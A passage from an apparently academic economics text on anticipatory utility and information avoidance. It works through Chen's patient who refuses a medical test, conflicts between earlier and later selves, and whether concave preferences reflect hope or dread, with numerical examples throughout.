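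The curvature of φ therefore determines the difference between two degrees of risk aversion, but not the level of either. Suppose another owner of the same ticket has u(x) = √x and φ(v) = v². He values the late draw at $25 and the early draw at $50, so he would pay to have the draw early even though he is risk-averse about the late one. Buying insurance or holding safe assets is thus weak evidence that a person will avoid information.

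The link with curvature does not depend on expected utility, although it is harder to state without it. In *Intrinsic Preference for Information*, Grant, Kajii and Polak (1998) dropped both expected utility and the step-by-step structure of the Kreps–Porteus model. They found that for smooth preferences, convexity of a suitable derivative still characterises people who like information for its own sake. They also constructed an example of a person who always likes information and whose preferences keep the step-by-step structure but violate expected utility.

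The timing interpretation also limits what an observer can infer. In a recursive model, the person replaces each late lottery with the sure outcome he likes equally well, and treats early news as a lottery over those sure outcomes. Dillenberger and Raymond prove that preferences have the form of Caplin and Leahy's model exactly when they have a recursive form with expected utility at the first stage. So if a person cannot act on the news, any choices that dread would explain can be explained equally well by a dislike of early risk. An observer can infer from the choices that φ is concave, but not which feeling, if any, makes it so.

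### A patient who refuses useful information

When the person can act on the news, his continuation utility after the news averages more than w. He gains from the higher average and, if φ is concave, loses from the spread around it. Chen's patient can accept treatment if the test shows that he is sick, which raises his continuation utility in that case from 0.2 to 0.3. With φ(v) = √v, the comparison is

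refusing: √0.6 = 0.7746

testing: 0.5·√1 + 0.5·√0.3 = 0.7739.

He refuses a test that would raise his expected outcome from 0.60 to 0.65. He likes the test only as much as a sure v of 0.7739², or about 0.599. The spread between good and bad results therefore lowers the test's value to him by 0.65 − 0.599 = 0.051 in units of v, slightly more than the instrumental value of 0.05.

How good must the treatment be to change his mind? Let α be the probability that he is healthy, ℓ his continuation utility if he is sick and untreated, and x his continuation utility if he is sick and treated. As in Chen's model, φ(1) = 1. He takes the test if

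α + (1 − α)·φ(x) ≥ φ(α + (1 − α)·ℓ).

Solving for x gives the threshold

x ≥ φ⁻¹( [φ(α + (1 − α)·ℓ) − α] / (1 − α) ),

where φ⁻¹ turns a value of φ(v) back into v. With φ(v) = √v, α = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.2, the expression in square brackets is 0.2746. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.5492, and squaring that gives about 0.302. Under standard theory φ(v) = v, and the threshold is ℓ itself, 0.2, because any treatment that helps at all justifies a free test. The patient's treatment brings him to 0.3 and just misses his threshold.

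Chen writes the same condition as a limit on the cost of treatment. If treatment raises a sick patient's chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.5, the patient takes the test as long as treatment costs him less than about 0.198. Under standard theory, he would accept a cost of up to 0.3. Making treatment cheaper or less painful can therefore lead him to take a test he would otherwise refuse, even if the test itself is free and painless.

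The threshold also rises with the patient's confidence that he is healthy, from about 0.227 when his probability of being healthy is 0.1 to about 0.350 when it is 0.9. If the treatment is worth 0.3, he takes the test when that probability is below about 0.49 and refuses when it is above. The square root is flattest near v = 1, so a small chance of illness hardly troubles a confident patient, but a bad result would move him to a much steeper part of the curve. A pessimistic patient has already lost most of his peace of mind, and the test is also his only way to get treatment.

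### Comparing people

Suppose Ann and Ben face the same choice, with the same beliefs and the same utility from each final outcome, but have different distortion functions. Ann's is a concave transformation of Ben's, meaning φ_A(v) = g(φ_B(v)) for some increasing and concave function g. Then Ann refuses the information whenever Ben does.

To prove this, let w be their continuation utility without the information and v their continuation utility after it, including the benefit of any decision it improves. If Ben refuses, φ_B(w) ≥ E[φ_B(v)]. Since g is increasing, applying it to both sides preserves the inequality, and since g is concave, Jensen's inequality gives the last step:

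φ_A(w) = g(φ_B(w)) ≥ g(E[φ_B(v)]) ≥ E[g(φ_B(v))] = E[φ_A(v)].

So Ann refuses too. The proof holds for useful as well as useless information because it does not require w to be the average of v. It also does not require Ben to be an avoider. If his φ is linear, the proof reduces to the first half of the curvature theorem.

A partial converse also holds. If Ben's φ is concave and Ann refuses whenever Ben refuses or is indifferent, then g must be concave. For any two levels of v after the news, we can construct a decision that is just useful enough to leave Ben indifferent. Ann's refusal then gives the inequality that defines concavity for g.

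For a patient with even odds and an untreated utility of 0.2, increasingly concave functions give the following thresholds.

| Distortion function φ(v) | Lowest treated utility at which he takes the test |
|---|---|
| v | 0.200 |
| v^0.75 | 0.259 |
| √v | 0.302 |
| v^0.25 | 0.334 |
| 1 + ln v | 0.360 |

More extreme functions push the threshold higher, but never above 0.6, which is his continuation utility without the test. If treatment raised a sick patient's utility to 0.6, even a bad result would leave him no worse off than not testing, and every patient with an increasing φ would take the test. The model therefore predicts that no patient, however anxious, refuses a free test for a disease that doctors can cure easily and completely. A refusal would be evidence against the model, unless the patient disliked something else about the test, such as the needle.

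For small pieces of news, one number is enough to compare people. Let A(w) = −φ″(w)/φ′(w), which is larger when φ bends more sharply. If I is the instrumental value of the news, a second-order approximation gives

E[φ(v)] − φ(w) ≈ φ′(w)·(I − ½·A(w)·E[(v − w)²]).

The person refuses if the second term in the brackets exceeds the first. A concave transformation of φ raises A at every level of v. The approximation works fairly well for the patient even though his news is not small. His A is 0.833 and the average squared change in v is 0.125, so the estimated emotional loss is 0.052, slightly more than the instrumental value of 0.05.

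### Why partial information can be best

If nothing depends on the news, a person with a concave φ wants as little of it as possible. A useful decision can change this, because φ and the decision bend his utility in opposite directions. Let q be the probability that he is healthy and V(q) his continuation utility from the best action at that belief. At date 1 he values belief q at W(q) = φ(V(q)). Where V is smooth,

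W″ = φ″(V)·(V′)² + φ′(V)·V″.

The first term is negative because φ is concave, and the second is positive or zero because V is convex. Their sum can have either sign, and the sign can change from one belief to another.

In the version of the example where the patient can have treatment without a test, V(q) is the larger of 0.2 + 0.8q (no treatment) and 0.3 + 0.5q (treatment). The two lines cross at q = 1/3. On either side, W is the square root of a straight line and therefore concave. At the crossing, its slope jumps from about 0.37 to about 0.59, which creates a convex kink. So W is neither concave nor convex, and neither half of the curvature theorem applies. Chen calls this lack of convexity the defining feature of the doctor's problem of what to disclose.

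The patient who refuses the perfect test may therefore accept a worse one, such as a test that is always negative for healthy patients but detects only a share d of the sick. Doctors again offer treatment only after a positive result. After a positive result, the patient knows he is sick and accepts treatment worth 0.3. After a negative result, he is more hopeful but not certain that he is healthy, and his continuation utility is (0.6 − 0.1d)/(1 − 0.5d). In the table, the emotional cost is the average of v minus the sure level of v that he likes equally well.

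| Share of the sick detected | Instrumental value | Emotional cost | Average of √v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7746 |
| 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0076 | 0.7778 |
| 0.54 | 0.0270 | 0.0198 | 0.7792 |
| 0.75 | 0.0375 | 0.0319 | 0.7782 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0511 | 0.7739 |

A test's instrumental value rises in proportion to the number of cases it detects, but the emotional harm rises faster. His favorite of these tests detects about 54 percent of cases, and no other kind of signal would suit him better. He would refuse only those that miss less than 3 percent. The exact numbers depend on the square root and on how close his decision was before the test, but the example shows that a person can refuse a conclusive test and still want some information.

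Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008), in *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information*, give a more general account of when this happens. In their model, two outcomes are equally likely. The person chooses how accurate a signal to receive, then picks an action and loses the square of the distance between the action and the outcome. They find that partial information is best when φ is concave enough to make full information unattractive, but not so concave that even a little information makes him worse off. The two outcomes must also be less than one unit apart, because otherwise he loses too much from a poorly chosen action. When φ is more concave than this, he prefers either no information or all of it.

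Their result also shows that the way a model measures the loss from mistakes matters. In Kőszegi's model of patients, the loss from a wrong action is proportional to the size of the error. As the two outcomes move closer together, that loss shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, while the emotional harm shrinks with the square of the distance, so small news is always worth having. With Barigozzi and Levaggi's squared loss, both shrink at the same rate, and a person may refuse even minor news. In the limit, the approximation above gives an exact condition for their model: the person refuses if A is greater than 2 and listens if it is less. Someone who needs only a roughly suitable action may therefore avoid news about small worries as well as large ones.

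People are harder to compare once they can choose among many signals. Curello and Sinander (2026), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, study a sender who decides how much to reveal about an uncertain quantity and whose payoff depends on its expected value. The same mathematics applies to a person who decides how much to learn. Their results imply that if Ann's φ is a concave transformation of Ben's, she never chooses a strictly more informative signal than he does. If only two outcomes are possible, such as health and illness, her signal is either less informative than his or equally informative.

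With more outcomes, their choices may be impossible to rank. In one of Curello and Sinander's constructions, the sender with the weaker taste for information reveals only whether the outcome is above a certain cut-off. The sender with the stronger taste reveals exactly how bad the worst outcomes are but lumps all the others together, including some on each side of that cut-off. Similarly, a more avoidant patient could ask whether his disease is serious, while a less avoidant one asks to be told how long he has to live only if his case is among the worst.

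## In what sense do a person's earlier and later selves play a game?

Chen's patient decides at date 1 whether to take the test and at date 2 whether to accept treatment. Caplin and Leahy treat such a person as two decision-makers, self 1 and self 2. Self 1's feelings depend on what he expects self 2 to do, but those feelings have passed by the time self 2 acts.

### Plans that the later self will carry out

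At date 2, nothing can change u₁, the utility of the state of mind at date 1. Self 2 therefore chooses the option with the highest expected u₂ and ignores how anticipating his choice felt at date 1. Self 1 cares about the sum of u₁ and u₂. He also predicts self 2's choice correctly, so he cannot calm himself by expecting something that self 2 will not do.

Self 1 can therefore choose only consistent strategies, which are plans that self 2 will want to carry out when the time comes. He finds the best one by working backwards. For each action he could take at date 1, and each piece of news that might follow, he works out what self 2 would do. This gives him the probabilities of the final outcomes, which determine his state of mind while he waits. He then picks the action with the highest average of u₁ + u₂.

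Suppose self 2 must choose between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that yields 1.1 or 0 with equal probability. Expecting the gamble makes self 1 anxious, which lowers his utility by 0.1. His total utility depends on what he expects and on what self 2 does.

| Self 1 expects | Self 2 takes the sure 0.5 | Self 2 gambles |
|---|---|---|
| The sure 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| The gamble | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Self 2 gambles, because 0.55 is more than 0.5 and any anxiety is already in the past. Self 1 foresees this and gets 0.45, although he would get 0.50 if he could rely on self 2 to take the sure option. He cannot get the 0.55 in the top row, because he would have to be wrong about what self 2 will choose.

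Robert Strotz began the study of such conflicts in the 1950s. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, use the standard labels for the ways people deal with them. A resolute person sticks to his original plan, which would give 0.50 here. A naive person plans to take the sure option, feels calm, and then gambles, which gives 0.55. Caplin and Leahy's self 1 is sophisticated: he foresees his later choice, and he does worst of the three. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, notes that people with anticipatory feelings may prefer not to be rational, while people who care only about physical outcomes never do.

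### Ties, and why a best plan exists

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player could gain by departing from his own plan at any point, including points the players do not expect to reach. Self 2's plan to maximise u₂ in every situation and self 1's best response to it form such an equilibrium.

There can be several equilibria if self 2 is sometimes indifferent. If the gamble paid 1.0 instead of 1.1, its average payoff would be 0.5, and self 2 would be indifferent between it and the sure option. In one equilibrium, self 2 would take the sure option and self 1 would get 0.5. In another, self 2 would gamble and self 1 would get 0.4. Caplin and Leahy follow Strotz in assuming that self 2, when indifferent, does what self 1 prefers. Their solution is therefore the subgame-perfect equilibrium that self 1 likes best.

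Without this rule there might be no best plan. In the earlier example of the gamble that yields 1.1 or 0, suppose self 1 can set a penalty for self 2 if he gambles, but setting it lowers self 1's own payoff by a fifth of the penalty. A penalty of 0.05 leaves self 2 indifferent, so under Strotz's rule he takes the sure option and self 1 gets 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. If self 2 gambled whenever he was indifferent, the penalty would have to be more than 0.05. Any such penalty could be reduced slightly and still work, which would raise self 1's payoff, so there would be no best penalty.

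With the rule in place, the existence of an equilibrium follows from a theorem that Christopher Harris proved in 1985. He showed that a game in which the players move in turn and see every earlier move has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the sets of actions are closed and bounded and the utilities are continuous. This holds even with infinitely many possible actions.

### Paying to lose an option

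The anxious gambler would pay up to 0.05 at date 1 to remove the gamble from self 2's options. In standard theory nobody would pay for this, since a person can ignore an option he does not want.

Caplin and Leahy's example of commitment is buying a non-refundable ticket. Suppose a man values an evening at a concert at 0.6 and an evening at home at 0.5, and the ticket's price is equivalent to a loss of 0.2. Looking forward to the concert would be worth another 0.2. If he waits to buy a ticket at the door, going will be worth only 0.4, so he will stay at home. Because he knows this in advance, he can't look forward to the concert, and his total is 0.5.

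If he buys a non-refundable ticket in advance, he has spent the money whether or not he goes. Self 2 compares 0.6 for the concert with 0.5 for staying at home, and goes. The man's total, including the price and the pleasure of looking forward to the concert, is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. A refundable ticket would not help him, because staying at home with the refund would be worth 0.7 to self 2.

### Does the conflict survive in the simplified model?

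In the simplified model, self 1's utility once the news has arrived is φ(v), while self 2's is v. Because φ is increasing, any option that raises v also raises φ(v). The two selves therefore rank every date-2 action alike, and self 1 has no reason to restrict self 2's options. For example, both selves of a patient who has learned that he is sick prefer treatment, because it raises v from 0.2 to 0.3 and φ(v) from √0.2 to √0.3.

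The anxious gambler does not fit this model. The sure option gives him v = 0.5 and the gamble gives him v = 0.55. The emotional term h would have to fall by 0.1 between these two values to reproduce his anxiety. φ would then fall by 0.05, but it must rise with v.

The formula is also a case of the one that Kreps and Porteus derived for temporal lotteries. In their model, utility at one date is a function of consumption at that date and of the expected utility at the next date:

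Uₜ = F(cₜ, E[Uₜ₊₁]).

Kubler and colleagues note that F is strictly increasing. With consumption at date 1 held fixed, φ takes the place of F. So if a change of plan makes the person better off at date 2, whatever the news, it also makes him better off at date 1. Such preferences are therefore time-consistent, meaning that the person never wants to abandon a plan he earlier thought best.

Kőszegi defines time consistency for people with anticipatory feelings. A person is time-consistent if, whenever self 1 expects one option and self 2 would rather switch to another, self 1 would also have preferred to expect and receive that other option. The gambler fails this test, but everyone in the simplified model passes it. Kőszegi also proves that, under a mild technical condition, a time-consistent person whose later utility is additively separable from earlier expectations behaves as Kreps and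 Porteus describe. Caplin and Leahy assume this separability, so their general model can predict different behavior from Kreps and Porteus's only when the selves conflict.

### What the selves still disagree about

The two selves can still disagree about news that has not yet arrived. The patient with φ(v) = √v refuses the test even though it would raise self 2's average utility from 0.60 to 0.65, so self 2 may wish self 1 had taken it. But self 2 does not make that choice, and the disagreement does not lead him to overturn any plan.

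If the doctor could run the test at date 2, just before treatment, self 2 would take it. Self 1 would be pleased, because he could spend date 1 without a result and still expect 0.65, which is worth √0.65 = 0.806 to him. The patient would refuse an early test and accept a late one, as he had planned.

Chen describes the patient's choices as a subgame-perfect equilibrium of an "intrapersonal game". That is formally correct, but the game is easy because self 1 agrees with every choice self 2 can make. Chen also says that the key assumption of psychological expected utility is a dynamic inconsistency, which he attributes to the time between the decision and the resolution of uncertainty. In the 2001 model, inconsistency can result but is not assumed. In Chen's own formula, dynamic inconsistency in the usual sense cannot occur. The patient is averse to risk that resolves at date 1 and neutral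 towards risk that resolves at date 2, but he knows this in advance and never changes his mind. The doctor in Chen's paper is the one tempted to break a promise, because she no longer has a reason to provide comforting information once the patient has taken the step it was meant to reward.

Kubler and colleagues show that caring about when risk resolves is separate from being inconsistent. People with Kreps and Porteus's preferences may care a great deal about the timing but still keep to their plans. In a model that Larry Selden and a co-author proposed in 1978, people are indifferent to the timing but will in general revise their plans as risk resolves.

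Chen's description would fit better if the patient had to wait longer. Suppose he waits through January and February, learns his fate in March, and has feelings worth h(v) = 2√v − v in each month of waiting. In February his utility is h(v) + v = 2√v. This is twice the earlier function, so he refuses a February test, which would give him 1.548 rather than 1.549. In January his utility also includes his January feelings. Expecting a February test would raise v from 0.60 to 0.65 and make January more pleasant, so in January he prefers a February test (2.510) to no test (2.498) or a January test (2.445). He therefore turns down a test in January and hopes to have one in February, but will refuse it when February comes.

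This conflict arises even though φ is increasing, because a February test would improve the patient's mood in January, and by February he no longer cares about his January mood. If his January utility were instead an increasing function of his February utility, as in Kreps and Porteus's formula, the conflict would disappear. These two possibilities are indistinguishable in the two-date model.

### When expectations change what the later self wants

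A game in which players' utilities depend directly on beliefs is a psychological game, a concept that John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she tips less than the driver expects. If she has M in her wallet and tips t when the driver expects τ, her utility is

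M − t − θ·max(τ − t, 0),

where θ measures how strongly she feels guilt. If θ is more than 1, she gives exactly what she thinks the driver expects. If she cared only about money, she would give nothing, whatever he expected.

Caplin and Leahy's self 1 also cares about his own beliefs about what self 2 will do. Self 2 cares only about the outcome, so self 1 can first work out what self 2 will choose and then form his own expectations. This method fails if self 2 can be disappointed, because self 2's best choice then depends on what self 1 expected, which in turn depends on what self 2 will choose.

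Kőszegi deals with this circularity by defining a personal equilibrium, in which each self chooses the best option given the expectations, and the expectations match the outcomes that self 2's choice produces. He describes it as a version of Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti's equilibrium for one person with two selves. In their theory of games that unfold over time, only players' initial beliefs affect utility, which would exclude a patient whose mood changes with a test result. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended the theory to beliefs that change during play.

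A person can have more than one personal equilibrium. Kőszegi's example, from his work with Matthew Rabin, is a shopper who hates getting less than she expected. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $60 to her. Getting more than she expected, in shoes or in money, adds the size of the gain to her utility, while getting less subtracts twice the size of the loss. If she expected to buy, leaving without the shoes feels like a $120 loss, and she buys at any price up to $90. If she expected not to buy, spending the money feels like a loss, and she refuses at any price above $40, so at $60 she does whatever she expected to do.

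Economists often assume that a person can choose the best of her personal equilibria, much as Caplin and Leahy let self 1 break ties. Kőszegi doubts that this is always possible. Someone who expects little from life may lack the energy to study or exercise, and so make her expectations come true, even though she would be happier if she had been optimistic.

An option can change the outcome even if nobody takes it. In another of Kőszegi's examples, an athlete recovering from knee surgery can train hard, train half-heartedly or not train at all. If she expects to train hard, she prefers to train half-heartedly, by a utility of 17 to 16. If she expects to train half-heartedly, she prefers not to train, by 9 to 8. She can correctly expect only not to train, which gives her 4. In a second version, she can hire a motivating trainer but can't train half-heartedly. If she expects not to train, she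 prefers to hire the trainer, by 5 to 4. If she expects to hire the trainer, she prefers to train hard alone, by 13 to 12. She ends up training hard alone, which gives her 16, and never hires the trainer. This could not happen in Caplin and Leahy's model, because self 2 ranks his options the same way whatever he expected.

Disappointment also gives self 1 a reason to want news, even if feelings during the wait are linear in beliefs. Suppose an employee will receive a bonus of either $10,000 or $20,000, with equal probability. Let T be the pain of getting the small bonus when she expected the large one, minus the pleasure of the opposite surprise. Kőszegi shows that learning the amount early is worth T/4 to her. But someone who wants full news may dislike partial news. A job seeker who is equally likely to get a great, a mediocre or a terrible job might want to know which, yet refuse to hear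 only whether it is the mediocre one. If it is not, she still has to wait to learn whether she got the best job or the worst, and disappointment would then hurt most. No distortion function φ makes a person want full news but refuse partial news in this way.

Kőszegi proves that, under the same technical condition as before, a model with anticipation must have at least one of three features to predict behavior that standard theory cannot: several equilibria that are not equally good, time inconsistency, or a preference for or against information that doesn't help with any decision. The simplified model has only the third.

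### Ignorance as self-restraint

A conflict between a person's earlier and later selves can lead him to avoid information even if he has no anticipatory feelings. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person who consumes something that may harm his future welfare. He can learn about the harm for free, but he cannot commit to future choices. They show that he may stop learning before he knows the truth.

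Suppose a man will be offered a drink on Tuesday. It would give him pleasure worth 4 and later do harm of either 6 or 12, with equal probability. He counts everything in the future at half its value. On Monday, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so he compares 4 with at least 6 and does not want to drink. On Tuesday, only the harm is in the future. Without more information, he compares 4 with half of 9, which is 4.5, and abstains. If he has learned that the harm is only 6, he compares 4 with 3 and drinks. On Monday, he therefore prefers not to find out how harmful the drink is.

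The man is afraid of reassuring news because it would weaken his self-control, whereas the anxious patient is afraid of a bad result. Being able to commit in advance would also affect them differently. If the man could bind himself on Monday not to drink, he would lose nothing by learning the truth. Promising to accept treatment would not change the patient's mind about the test, since he already expects to accept treatment. An experimenter could use either difference to tell the two motives apart.

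Ignorance can also benefit the earlier self and harm the later one. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports a restaurant-style experiment in which 58 percent of subjects chose to ignore free information about the calories in their meals, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. The paper attributes this to a mixture of impatience and guilt, with ignorance giving people an excuse to enjoy the meal.

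### Whose welfare counts?

Carrillo and Mariotti find that in their model every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for all of the person's selves than the equilibrium in which he learns everything, so there is sometimes no need to take sides between the selves. Chen's patient is a harder case.

| Measure of welfare | Refusing the test | Taking the test |
|---|---|---|
| Self 1's utility, √v | 0.7746 | 0.7739 |
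| Self 2's expected utility, v | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Probability of ending up healthy | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Chen's doctor maximises the probability in the last row, and so leaves out both the patient's feelings and the cost of treatment. Self 2 counts the cost but not the feelings.

The best argument for using self 1's utility is that it covers both dates. The patient's dread while he waits is as much a part of his life as his later illness, and self 2 ignores it only because he can no longer change it. Kőszegi shows that two selves can conflict even if they have the same utility function over feelings and outcomes. The gambler's self 2 could agree that a calm wait followed by the sure 0.5 would have been better overall, and still gamble. If so, a commitment device would not benefit one self at the other's expense.

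But self 1 decides how much his own feelings matter while he is having them, and self 2 bears the consequences. A judge who gave self 2's interests some extra weight might overrule him. This patient is so close to indifference that adding 1.5 percent of self 2's utility to self 1's would favor the test.

The patient's choices cannot show whether she cares about the final outcome or about what she now expects it to be. Kőszegi compares a person who cares only about the first with a person who cares only about the second. If their expectations are correct, they make all the same decisions. But if a relative hid a fatal diagnosis from them, the deception would do nothing for the first person and would make the second happy. To distinguish them, Kőszegi imagines a representative who knows the person's preferences and chooses for her. The representative could decide whether she should hold a false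 belief, a choice she could never knowingly make for herself.

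## Is concavity a sign of hope?

A patient who turns down every test whose result he cannot act on, whatever his prior, has a concave φ. Economists often say that he is holding on to hope. Some define holding on to hope as having a concave φ, while others are making a claim about what he feels while he waits, which could be false.

### Hope defined by choices

In *Hope*, Chew and Ho (1994) say that a person experiences hope when she enjoys delaying the resolution of uncertainty. Suppose chance will give her one of two risky prospects for date 2. She is hopeful if she would rather learn at date 2 than at date 1 which prospect she has, and anxious if she would rather learn at date 1. If she never prefers the earlier date, she is "globally hopeful".

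Chew and Ho show that in a model like Kreps and Porteus's, a person is globally hopeful exactly when a certain function is concave. They call this function h, but it plays the role of φ and is not the emotional term. Concavity is therefore a sign of hope by their definition of the word.

They treat choosing late news as "prima facie evidence" of hope, because late news usually makes it harder to plan. Choosing early news is more difficult to interpret, since the person may be anxious or may just want to plan.

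The definition also covers people few would call hopeful. Chew and Ho mention someone who puts off learning whether he has a disease because the news could spoil his enjoyment of the present. His choice counts as hope under the definition, even though his motive sounds like dread. The passage from Schopenhauer that opens their article also mixes hope and dread. A man waiting for a letter with an important decision is partly glad when it doesn't arrive, because he is left in peace for now and can go on enjoying his "hopeful uncertainty".

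*Preference for hope* (Chen, 2022), a short article on risk taking and the resolution of uncertainty, also proposes a behavioral definition of hope. Definitions of this kind let an economist identify hope without asking anyone how they feel. But hope defined this way cannot explain why someone delays news, because it is defined as that delay.

### The argument from diminishing returns

In *Information Greenhouse*, Chen makes a more substantial claim. He interprets the emotional term, φ(v) − v, as the emotional value of hope, and he assumes that hope has a diminishing marginal benefit. The argument has five steps:

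1. The patient's utility at date 1 is v + h(v), where h(v) is the value of his feelings about his prospects.
2. Those feelings are hope.
3. Each further improvement in his prospects adds less to the value of his hope than the one before, so h is concave.
4. Since h is concave, so is φ.
5. By the curvature theorem, he avoids news that he cannot use.

All the psychology is in steps 2 and 3. Without step 3, the patient might greatly enjoy hoping and still not mind the test. If hope grew in proportion to v, h would be a straight line and he would not care whether he learned the result.

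Diminishing returns could also explain why most lottery players buy one or a few tickets every week instead of many tickets for a single draw. In *'Let me dream on!' Anticipatory emotions and preference for timing in lotteries*, Kocher, Krawczyk and van Winden (2010) suggest that this is because the pleasure of anticipation grows less than proportionally with the stakes. With φ(v) = √v, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of the prize gives a player hope worth about 0.0010. Two such tickets for the same draw give about 0.0014, while one ticket in each of two draws gives 0.0020.

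Chen argues that hope makes h concave. We could infer hope from concavity only if we also knew that no other feeling makes h concave.

### Does the square root describe hope?

If φ(v) = √v, the emotional term is h(v) = √v − v. In the table, v is the probability of a good outcome.

| v | φ(v) = √v | h(v) = √v − v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.207 |
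| 0.75 | 0.866 | 0.116 |
| 0.90 | 0.949 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The slope of h is 1/(2√v) − 1, which is zero at v = 0.25. Good news raises hope up to that point and lowers it afterwards, although φ itself keeps rising. On this account, a 1 percent chance gives nearly twice as much hope as a 90 percent chance.

This gives a strange picture of the patient who has even odds of being healthy and no treatment if he is sick. Without the test, v is 0.6 and his hope is worth 0.175. A bad result lowers v to 0.2 but raises the value of his hope to 0.247, while a good result reduces it to zero. On average the test lowers the value of his hope to 0.124, so he refuses it, but the whole loss comes from the good result. People who say a patient avoids a test to keep his hope alive usually mean that he fears a bad result.

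Still, this account partly matches the way people talk about hope. Bury (2017), in *The Psychology of Hope*, reviews a 1990 study by James Averill, who had earlier run the shock experiment with Rosenn, and two colleagues. Their participants said that hope arises when an unlikely outcome becomes more likely, or when a certain one becomes less certain. A curve with a peak in the middle implies the same. Most participants thought people should hope only for things with a slightly better than even chance, but people often break this rule, for instance when they play the lottery.

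Bury also compared how much hope and optimism people felt at different levels of perceived likelihood. Optimism rose linearly with likelihood. Among people with a personal stake in the outcome, hope rose steeply at low likelihoods, levelled off and then rose again. When participants had to choose between the two words, they tended to pick hope for poor odds and optimism for good ones. Bury's explanation is that people use "hope" loosely when prospects are good.

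The choice of words fits the square root better than the ratings do, because the ratings never fall. If h had the same shape as the ratings, φ would be concave at low values of v and convex at high ones, and people would avoid news mainly when their prospects were poor. But the shapes could differ, because a rating measures how strongly someone hopes, while h measures what the hope is worth to him.

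### Hope in psychology and philosophy

*Information Greenhouse* belongs to economics, and *Abandon Hope All Ye Who Enter Here?* describes hope as a subject absent from that field, although psychologists, theologians and philosophers have written about it at length.

Psychologists disagree about whether hope requires good odds. In 1969 Ezra Stotland tied hopefulness to the perceived probability of reaching a goal. In C. R. Snyder's theory, which has dominated later research, hopeful people can see routes to their goals and believe they can follow them, so hope grows with confidence. Richard Lazarus required only a belief that a good outcome is possible. Bury agrees, arguing that someone who expects to succeed has no need to hope, and adds that the outcome must matter to the person. The philosopher R. S. Downie also held that people can hope for things they consider highly improbable.

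If hope requires only that the good outcome be possible, it has extreme diminishing returns. Suppose hope is worth a fixed amount c whenever v is above zero, and nothing when v is zero. A patient with no decision to make would then refuse any news that might rule out the good outcome, but would be indifferent to news that could make it less likely without ruling it out. In Stotland's account, however, hope might well be proportional to probability, in which case it would give him no reason to avoid news.

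The philosopher Philip Pettit describes hope as something people deliberately sustain. They act as if they could reach a goal, without persuading themselves that they probably will. This kind of hope changes what people do, and the simplified model cannot represent it because self 2's choice depends only on v.

Measuring hope with a single number also leaves out what the patient is hoping for. Bury cites research on people with terminal cancer who stop hoping for a cure and start hoping to live longer than expected, or to have their pain well controlled. After a bad result, Chen's patient may similarly shift from hoping that he was healthy all along to hoping that he will recover. That would make the rise in his hope from 0.175 to 0.247 less strange, though he might not feel that the new hope makes up for losing the old one.

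Lazarus thought that hope was not usually pleasant. He called it a "yearning for amelioration of a dreaded outcome", which suggests that hope and dread often occur together. They are even harder to separate in the simplified model.

### Why dread can lead to the same choices

Consider a patient who feels no hope, only dread of a bad outcome, which eases as his prospects improve:

φ(v) = v − k(1 − v)².

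Here k is a positive number that measures the strength of his dread. The emotional term, −k(1 − v)², is −k if the bad outcome is certain and zero if the good outcome is certain. Now add the constant k:

v − k(1 − v)² + k = v + k(2v − v²).

The emotional term is now k(2v − v²). It is zero when the good outcome is impossible, and it rises more and more slowly as v increases. It therefore represents hope with diminishing returns, as Chen's argument requires.

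Both functions rank all information identically, because adding k to φ raises the patient's utility by k after every possible message and also if he hears nothing. Suppose k = 1. For the patient without a treatment, the test lowers the average value of his feelings from −0.16 to −0.32 if he feels dread, and from 0.84 to 0.68 if he feels hope. He loses 0.16 in either case, so he refuses the test.

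Rescaling φ does not affect his choices either. Dividing v + k(2v − v²) by 1 + k gives a function that runs from 0 to 1, with the emotional term

[k/(1 + k)]·v(1 − v).

This describes hope that peaks at even odds. With k = 1, the same choices about information therefore fit three accounts of the patient's feelings.

| v | Dread that eases | Hope that grows | Hope that peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
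| 0.25 | −0.56 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | −0.06 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Chen imposes the condition φ(1) = 1, but this is not enough to distinguish hope from dread because it leaves φ(0) free. The functions √v and 2√v − 1 both equal 1 at v = 1 and lead to the same choices. For √v, the emotional term is positive at every v between 0 and 1. For 2√v − 1, it is −(1 − √v)², which is negative until the good outcome is certain. An economist could exclude the second function by also requiring φ(0) = 0, but would then be assuming that someone certain of the worst outcome feels no dread.

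The peak at v = 0.25 therefore depends on the choice of scale, just as the label does. The patient's decisions show only that improvements in his prospects affect his feelings most when his prospects are poor.

The feeling in the 2001 model can also go by different names. Kocher and colleagues restate the model with a variable for anxiety, then use the same variable for anticipatory feelings in general. They doubt Caplin and Leahy's assumption that variance makes people anxious, at least for lottery players, who pay for a gamble with very high variance.

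### How to tell hope from dread

The constant k has no effect on choices about information because the patient waits equally long whatever he chooses. But k matters if he can change the length of the wait. Suppose that he will learn nothing until the outcome arrives, and that his utility is v + T·h(v) if he waits T months. With v = 0.6 and k = 0.1, each month lowers his utility by 0.016 if he feels dread, so he would prefer a shorter wait. If he feels hope, each month raises his utility by 0.084, and he would prefer a longer one. An experimenter who uses this test has to change the timing of the outcome as well as the news, because changing only the timing of the news tests the curvature of φ again.

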